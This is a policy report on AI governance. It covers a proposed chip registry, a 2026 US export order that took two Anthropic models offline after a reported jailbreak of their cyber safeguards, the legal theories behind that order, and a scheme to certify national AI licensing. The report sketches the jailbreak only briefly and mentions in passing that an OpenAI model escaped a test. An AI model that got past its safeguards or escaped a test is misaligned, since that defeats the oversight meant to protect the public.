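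The agreement would develop in four phases. Parties would first give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the second phase, they would audit the chain of custody, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would have to account for it. The third phase would add security features built into the chips. Parties would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the fourth phase. If the first two phases had existed in 2023, senators would not have needed to ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips went to Megaspeed.

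The Kimberley Process is a precedent for trading only with states that meet a standard. It tries to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars. Since 2003 its participants have traded rough diamonds only with one another, and each must have adequate controls in its own law. WTO members granted a waiver so that the scheme would not breach trade rules. Parties to a chip agreement could seek a similar waiver, but China could probably block it because the WTO normally decides by consensus.

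Belfield concedes that the scheme would reward smuggling and encourage excluded countries to build their own chips. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might also resent letting a few suppliers decide who qualifies. China could see the scheme as hostile, though Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the 2024 controls did not. The United States has since offered China H200s without asking for any safeguards, so that incentive is now weaker. For the scheme to work, the United States would have to stop using chips as leverage in trade talks, because no state will accept inspections if it can get the same chips through trade concessions such as buying soybeans.

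The condition is harder to apply to the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together could cut off an American developer's supply of new chips, but they are unlikely to try because Taiwan depends on American arms and all four depend on American technology. Belfield proposes letting domestic companies accumulate enough chips for the largest training runs only if they accept oversight. In the United States, this would require a new act of Congress on domestic purchases, since the 2018 statute deals with exports.

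## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order against a finished AI model under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the chip rules. The United States acted alone, and no treaty required it to act. Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide within hours of receiving the order.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

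On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. His main demand was that, until further notice, Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had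 90 minutes to comply.

In US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers foreign companies and governments. The order therefore left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

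### Two accounts of the reason

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), which relies on Reuters, reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The letter did not explain how they might do so.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside the company's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),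 told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

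Anthropic then spent two weeks examining the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep that ability from China.

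That comparison is good evidence about the reported jailbreak, but the government may have been worried about future ones. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a way to bypass such safeguards entirely. They failed within three days of the launch, so officials had some reason for concern. It is hard to judge whether that justified a worldwide shutdown, because Commerce has not published its evaluation.

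The government's motives are also open to question. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and the two were still in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

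### The terms of release

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", which he listed in an annex. Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could also use it. The letter did not mention Fable 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes passages in which Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and in which he reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

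Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers began to regain access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises continue older arrangements. Treaty proposals include much the same measures, but no statute requires Anthropic to keep its promises or its competitors to match them.

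### A private letter with immediate effect

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that US agencies normally hold before making a rule.

BIS has often used these letters to block chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern specific buyers and often come before a public rule. The article calls the breadth of this order, which cut off all foreign customers, unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they review licence applications.

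The letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but the law firm knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

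The government could answer that a Chinese agency might open an account through a front company in Canada, just as it has not always been possible to tell from a Singaporean address who would use a chip. That is a good reason to make Anthropic screen its customers, but a weaker one for cutting off a hospital in Toronto.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in a letter dated 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

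Not all export lawyers think the order was far-fetched. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model has the mix of civilian and military uses they exist to govern. That argument is reasonable as policy but harder to support in law, because BIS regulates particular items and particular ways of transferring them, and neither fits a chatbot very well.

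The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. Lutnick did not identify any product for which Fable 5 supplied such information. Mayer Brown observes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule would have covered only the weights of some models.

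### Does a model's reply release technology?

The letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. The last is called a deemed export, because US law treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country.

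Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. If the weights of Fable 5 are controlled, letting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco work directly with them is a deemed export to Canada.

If a paralegal in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the paralegal receives only a reply, and the weights stay on the servers that run the model for Anthropic. If a Canadian student in Chicago makes the same request, nothing has to cross a border, so the Commerce Department would have to rely entirely on the deemed export rule and show that the reply "releases" the model's technology.

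Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release, because the technology has to be revealed. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A competitor that did this well would acquire much of the model's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to contest because it has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have distilled its models.

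The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The essay argues that a chatbot's replies likewise should not count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

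This comparison seems right for the student in Chicago, but it applies less well to the paralegal in Toronto, because the exclusion concerns people inside the United States and sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. If Anthropic's complaints are accurate, extracting useful abilities from a model at scale is also easier than the comparison suggests. But distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so it would be a much better reason to limit suspicious accounts than to bar a person who asks ten questions a day.

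The BIS opinions on cloud computing, which had let Chinese developers rent chips in Malaysia, are a stronger objection because they also cover users abroad. Under them, remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Businesses have relied on this advice for years, and it was still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought BIS lacked this power, but courts are wary of reading much into a bill that has not become law, and members may have wanted only to remove any doubt. The November rule on rental is at least consistent with the older advice, because it controls the chips and not the remote access.

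Anthropic might also have argued that export law did not apply, because section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this plausible, since Anthropic had made Fable 5 widely available. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the others, because Anthropic would be claiming both that its users never received the model, so there was no release, and that it had published the model to them. A lawyer can plead both, but a judge would probably find the argument that there was no release more convincing.

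Rozenshtein suggested that the government could also argue that an individual reply is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a regulated item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This would solve the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the reply, but it would not easily support a ban on every reply to every foreigner, including the contract summary. For a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

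The president's emergency economic powers might not have been a better basis for the order. The Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so they can cover services as well as goods. But Congress has barred the president from using them to control "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein found the government's legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. Both assessments seem fair, because the authority is strongest for the weights and weakest for a foreigner's ordinary conversation inside the United States. But a control on weights alone would not have addressed the government's stated concern, because foreign customers could still have tried the jailbreak. It would also have excluded some of the engineers best able to repair Fable 5's safeguards.

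### One customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, DC, to have the order set aside. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argues, among other things, that Commerce exceeded its powers under the 2018 statute.

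That statute makes such suits difficult because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a US agency in court. Legion cannot simply argue that the order was unreasonable or badly explained. It probably has to show that Commerce lacked the power to issue the order, or that the order violated the Constitution.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so there was no longer an order for a judge to set aside. Federal courts normally dismiss such a case as moot unless the government could reasonably be expected to do the same thing again. Legion could point out that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements and that Kessler later defended the use of such letters. Even so, an 18-day control can do a lot of damage and end before any court rules on its legality.

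### A voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that officials had 60 days to write a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary procedure for developers. The executive order left officials to define the "covered frontier models" it applied to. It also stated that the relevant section did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

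A president could hardly have written the executive order differently because, as a Just Security article pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one. The June letter to Anthropic showed that officials believed they had found an existing statute that allowed it.

OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, after showing officials what the model could do. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not want such a procedure to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

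The GPT-5.6 episode weakens the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic. Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the order was the start of a policy for the whole industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendlier to the administration's technology policy than most of its critics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

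Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that the US now has a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the executive decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos 5 in the same way. He objects that the president can do so secretly, and could favour a company he has invested in or withhold a model from political opponents. He again described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026.

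Licensing normally means that an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed such permission for any foreign release. No published rule forbade OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6, and it could have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure.

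Conner's description is therefore accurate for the release of leading American models, although the legal basis for the threat behind it is uncertain. A developer with enough money and patience might challenge the threat in court, but none has an obvious reason to, since the case could outlast the model's commercial life.

This system also lacks most of what makes licensing useful. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expect a decision within some period and usually appeal. The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details of the tests should stay secret, but argues that a developer should at least be able to find out whether its model is covered. It suggests a public threshold of computing power or capability alongside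 the classified tests.

The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the government's view of its legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy also weakens the framework as a safety measure, because when the government clears a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it passed a demanding test or its developer had good connections.

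Anthropic does not object to the government having this power. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism. Rozenshtein and Conner both want Congress to write the standards and procedure into law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes one attempt, the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced in July after an OpenAI model escaped a test. Conner also wants compulsory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

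### A switch in one country's hands

No international instrument works nearly as fast. MIRI's draft treaty would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, and Anthropic disabled both models in far less time than that. The order worked quickly because Anthropic was within reach of American courts and prosecutors, and because it had kept the weights to itself and could cut off every user centrally. An order against a developer that had already published its weights would have achieved very little.

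The order also stopped much less than it seemed to, since Anthropic could still train larger models and its American staff could still use the two models. Export law might slow a training run by keeping foreign engineers away from the weights, but it does not forbid an American company to train a model in the United States. It is also a poor remedy for that summer's break-ins, which resulted from how organisations tested their agents, not from which customers could use them.

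Under international law, the United States could easily claim jurisdiction because Anthropic is an American company on American territory. Other governments had almost no legal means to influence the decision. Countries have no general duty to sell AI services abroad, and if a trade agreement created one, the United States would probably invoke the agreement's security exception. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who concluded that "It is never a good idea to have one option". If more governments follow that advice and turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights, the next American order will affect fewer people.

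Foreign governments also could not have ordered Anthropic to switch the model off. If Fable 5 had threatened Canadian hospitals and Washington had chosen to leave it online, Canada could still have blocked the service at home and complained that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence.

The order applied even to the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. From 12 June, the institute needed an American licence for further access because it is a foreign government body. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework also prevents developers from sharing new models with foreign governments. If it does, British officials may have to wait for US permission before testing a model that British hospitals and banks are about to use.

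## A proposal to certify each country's licensing of AI

An order like the one against Anthropic would be much harder to enforce against a developer that had moved abroad, and a country that licenses AI strictly may lose developers to one that does not. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the academic blog Völkerrechtsblog, calls this problem regulatory arbitrage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would check whether each state licenses and supervises AI developers to an agreed standard. It would certify states, not companies or models, and certified states would neither buy AI from uncertified states nor sell them chips.

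### From an agreed standard to a closed market

The organisation would first write a minimum standard with national regulators, companies and academics. Each state would then put the standard into its own law. Trager and colleagues outline a law with three kinds of licence.

| What needs a licence | Suggested trigger | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^24 FLOP of training compute | Advance details of data, training and hardware; a risk evaluation; controls on access after release |
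| A developer | Training above a set amount of compute | Secure systems; a record of obeying earlier rules |
| A data centre | More than about 1,000 AI chips | No service to unlicensed developers or projects; reports on chip purchases and large training runs |

Under this proposal, developers would need permission to train above 10^24 FLOP, and regulators would adjust that threshold as training methods improved. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP altogether.

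The organisation would next audit the state. Its auditors would check whether the law meets the standard and whether the authorities can enforce it, but they would not normally inspect developers. An international inspector who examines a leading model may learn how to build one, so Trager and colleagues leave that work to the national regulator. A state too small to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose penalties itself. Belfield, by contrast, would have an international agency do its own monitoring and inspections.

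The proposal would enforce certification through trade restrictions. Certified states would admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain was certified, and would not export advanced chips or models to uncertified states. In a stricter version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Members of an agreement often hope that someone else will take on the burden of punishing a cheat. Under the stricter version, the restrictions would apply by default, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing them.

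The organisation would need no legal powers of its own, because states would enforce certification through their national trade laws. Trager and colleagues therefore think states could create it without a treaty.

### Aviation, shipping and finance

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state licenses its own airlines, aircraft and pilots. Other states must recognise those certificates if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members. ICAO audits national regulators and publishes the results. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog credits this modest duty with the near-universal adoption of the standards, but concludes that such technical bodies "can recommend but cannot compel".

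National governments enforce ICAO standards by restricting airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign regulators against the standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US routes but could not add new ones. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The EU bans airlines outright. In June 2025 its list had 169 airlines, 142 of them banned because the regulators of 17 states were inadequate.

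States also get help to comply. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement, but it is hard to imagine it happening without common standards.

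In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its member states but cannot punish them, so ports enforce the rules. Under the Paris Memorandum, an arrangement between 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, inspectors have recently made about 17,000 inspections a year. In roughly 4 percent of them, the port detains the ship until its owner fixes the faults. The main safety convention also forbids ports to treat ships from non-member states more favourably, so a shipowner gains little in these ports by registering in a country outside the convention. But owners can still choose to register in a lenient member state, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register a large share of the world's tonnage.

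The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the closest model for AI, because it is not based on a treaty. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and by the following April it had written 40 recommendations for national law. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, counts only 39 members, but FATF (2019) claims commitments from more than 200 countries through nine regional bodies. Assessors examine each country's laws and 11 practical outcomes. Countries with serious gaps go on a "grey list", and those with the most serious gaps go on a "black list".

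By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 had since reformed and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. In June 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined the grey list while Algeria and Namibia left it, leaving 22 jurisdictions on the list, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) by New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs. In October FATF removed four more, including Bulgaria and Monaco, which leaves 18.

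A grey listing carries almost no formal penalty. FATF's *grey list* (2026) does not call for extra checks on listed countries, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks and investors become cautious anyway. A 2021 study by International Monetary Fund staff estimated that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Governments can also add their own measures. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* says the Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries itself.

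Countries that cannot or will not reform stay on the grey list for years. Haiti has been there since 2021 and Cameroon since 2023, and every deadline in their action plans has expired. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, report that FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform. FATF can also be slow to escalate against countries on its black list. Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) warned businesses in May that FATF would consider countermeasures against Myanmar unless it made further progress by June. At the end of October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF still wanted only enhanced checks on Myanmar, though it wanted countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

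Trager and colleagues cite a rise in compliance with FATF's recommendations, from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. That figure mostly measures whether countries have the required laws, and the FATF review it comes from found much weaker results in practice. No one knows whether criminals launder less money as a result.

FATF's slowness with new technology is also a worry for AI. It extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, but seven years later its members were still agreeing to apply them faster, according to Europa Press' *El GAFI saca a RDC, Costa de Marfil, Bulgaria y Mónaco* (2026).

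### A developer leaves London

Suppose Britain, the rest of Europe, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea are all certified. A developer in London wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but the British regulator refuses a licence because the company cannot show that it would protect the model's weights from theft. The company then moves to a state outside the scheme that has cheap electricity and no licensing law.

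The company cannot take its chips with it, because sending them abroad would be an export to an uncertified state. Suppliers in Taiwan and the United States have to refuse to sell it more for the same reason. The company cannot rent computing power from a large data centre in a certified state either, because the data centre would lose its own licence for serving an unlicensed project. It would have to use chips that are already in the new host country or smuggle them in. Smugglers could probably supply 1,000 H100s, which would finish the run in just under four months at the speed MIRI assumes, so the company could probably train this model. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take more than three years on the same chips, and by then the company's competitors would be far ahead.

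The developer's customers are easier to reach. A bank in Frankfurt that subscribed to the model would be breaking German law, and the regulator could fine it. Payment companies and cloud providers in certified states would probably drop the developer too. A student in Frankfurt could still use the model through a foreign connection, but revenue from students would not fund the next training run.

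The import rule is hardest to apply to goods made with the model. If a South Korean carmaker used it to write braking software, the rule would keep the car out of the EU, but no customs officer could tell from the finished code which model wrote it. Trager and colleagues point to the timber trade, where certified and uncertified wood look alike, so companies keep records at every step. The carmaker could likewise declare which AI tools it and its suppliers had used, with fines for false declarations. This might work for software inside a product, but not for incidental uses, such as a supplier's engineer once asking the model to summarise a manual. A workable rule would probably cover products that contain the model or run on it, and exclude most of those it had only helped to make.

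The host government is under pressure too, because its other AI companies lose the same chips and markets although they have done nothing wrong. Certification works best against countries that already have a sizeable AI industry, because those companies will lobby for it. A government without such an industry may be glad to have one rich developer and see little reason to change its law.

### What would the licence require?

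Trager and colleagues made their scheme conditional on enough international agreement about minimum standards, and there is still little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* expects existing bodies to continue the work, notably a joint AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. That subcommittee published a standard for managing AI in December 2023, but it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not which models are too dangerous to release. An inspector can test an aircraft wing against a known load, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a model's tendency to deceive its users.

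Trager and colleagues would reply that governments can build the organisation first and add standards as they agree on them. They wanted states to settle its structure within six months of a summit. The 1944 Chicago conference, with 52 governments present, took about a month. The first licences could deal with what regulators can already check, such as the protection of weights, the reporting of large training runs and the isolation of dangerous tests. This modest standard would have covered the failures behind most of the 2026 break-ins.

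*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts countries into tiers, suggests what an early audit could look like. To reach the top tier on AI agents, a country needs rules on agents' permissions, human oversight and traceability, and its regulators must have acted on them. Other criteria cover international recognition of certificates, joint investigations and rulings against foreign AI providers. An auditor could verify most of this from documents. A good score would show that a country has a working regulator, but not that the models it licenses are safe.

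Secrecy makes a technical standard harder to write. To set a compute threshold well, the organisation needs to know how efficient the newest training methods are, and the leading states will not want to reveal that. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a threshold without giving its reasons, though they admit that this would persuade fewer governments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) warns that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions, which seems right at least for standards.

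### Countries too important to exclude

The United States and China may both decline to join, and certified states would struggle to exclude them. A European government that cut off American AI would lose the models its hospitals and banks rely on, and soon its supply of Nvidia chips. FATF has the same difficulty. Its assessors gave the United States a failing grade in 2016 for its rules on who really owns companies, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not listed it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The EU bans 22 Russian airlines on safety grounds, but it had already closed its airspace to them before it imposed the ban.

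A year later, Trager co-wrote a more sceptical article, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). It finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and points out that great powers have not accepted monitoring as intrusive as the IAEA's inspections of smaller states. Certification avoids part of this problem because it sends auditors to regulators, not laboratories. But an audit still requires openness. The present American arrangement would fail at once because the government has not published its testing framework, so no auditor could compare it with anything.

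According to the 2023 proposal, the strict version is also fragile. If a key market left, others might follow, and the scheme could shrink to its weaker form or collapse. The strict version therefore depends on the United States and China wanting it. They might, if each wanted to license its own developers but feared that those developers would leave or that the other country would cheat. Belfield argues that states would want this assurance that others are not undercutting them, and that multinational developers would prefer similar rules everywhere. If both countries joined, certification would work well for dealing with everyone else.

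The Biden administration's export rule, since abandoned, unilaterally sorted countries into three tiers (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A country's tier depended mainly on its relations with the United States rather than on how well it regulated developers. A certificate would at least give an excluded country a way to qualify.

China has proposed an international AI organisation of its own, and a Völkerrechtsblog post builds on that idea by proposing a treaty body that could adopt binding standards for high-risk AI, starting with a framework convention and adding protocols. Each state would have an equal say in the plenary, whereas Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A treaty would bind its members more firmly than a list of certified countries would, but it would take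 longer, and a government that dislikes the standards could decline to ratify it. Poorer states have more reason to prefer a treaty, because under a FATF-style scheme a small group could write rules that shut them out of markets.

### Free downloads and military models

A customs rule works on things that cross a border and on people who pay for them. If the developer from the London example publishes its weights, a German company can download the model and run it on its own servers without further contact with the developer. Germany could forbid businesses to use it, much as it forbids pirated software, and large companies would mostly obey, but criminals would not. Data centres would have to report high-risk uses of advanced models, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many users would stay below the reporting threshold. The scheme deters a developer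 mainly by cutting its income, so it would do little to deter one that gives its models away.

Certified states could at least stop their own developers from adding to the problem. Regulators would use the proposed licences to control access to finished models and require measures against unauthorised copying.

Trager and colleagues leave a different kind of gap by exempting AI that is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. The Chicago Convention likewise covers only civil aircraft, and that has worked for 80 years, but airliners are easy to tell from fighter jets. General-purpose models can have both civilian and military uses, which makes the line harder to draw, as it is in the Council of Europe's convention. The definition helps somewhat, because a commercial model stays covered even if the army later buys it. But a government that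 wanted to protect a favourite developer could still take charge of that developer's largest training runs and call them military.

In reply, Trager and colleagues say that arms control is slow and should not delay civilian rules, and that methods tested on companies could later be applied to armies. Völkerrechtsblog also leaves military AI to separate treaties. Starting with civilian rules is sensible while private companies do most of the training, but the military exemption will matter more if governments start building the most capable models themselves.

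### Who writes the rules for the licence?

The companies that would have to obey the safety standards have much of the expertise needed to write them. Large developers could support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Two of Trager's eleven co-authors worked for Microsoft. The proposal would put civil society groups, technical experts and states without leading AI companies on the board, as the Forest Stewardship Council does in giving equal votes to environmental, social and economic members of its assembly. The compute thresholds also exempt most small firms.

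A balanced board would not prevent industry from capturing a national regulator. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of the American system as a whole would probably have rated it highly. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and certified states should likewise keep the right to block a particular AI model, whatever its home country's rating. This would weaken mutual recognition a little, but without it states would have to trust every certified regulator completely.

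### Would the import bans be legal?

World trade law generally forbids import bans and discrimination between members, with exceptions. For goods, Article XX(b) of the GATT permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not amount to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The agreement on services has a similar clause. Governments could also invoke the security exception, although it fits measures against a hostile state better than measures against a state with a weak regulator.

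A WTO panel decides whether a ban is necessary by considering how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass this test if they reduce the risk effectively and follow international standards. They are probably right about a ban on the model itself. A ban on every car whose designers had used the model would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict a lot of trade and make few people safer.

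A ban could be lawful even if scientists disagreed about the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on the 2001 WTO ruling that upheld France's ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". By analogy, a government could act on the warnings of serious AI researchers even if most of their colleagues disagreed. But asbestos was known to cause cancer, while the evidence that an advanced model could cause a catastrophe is mostly indirect.

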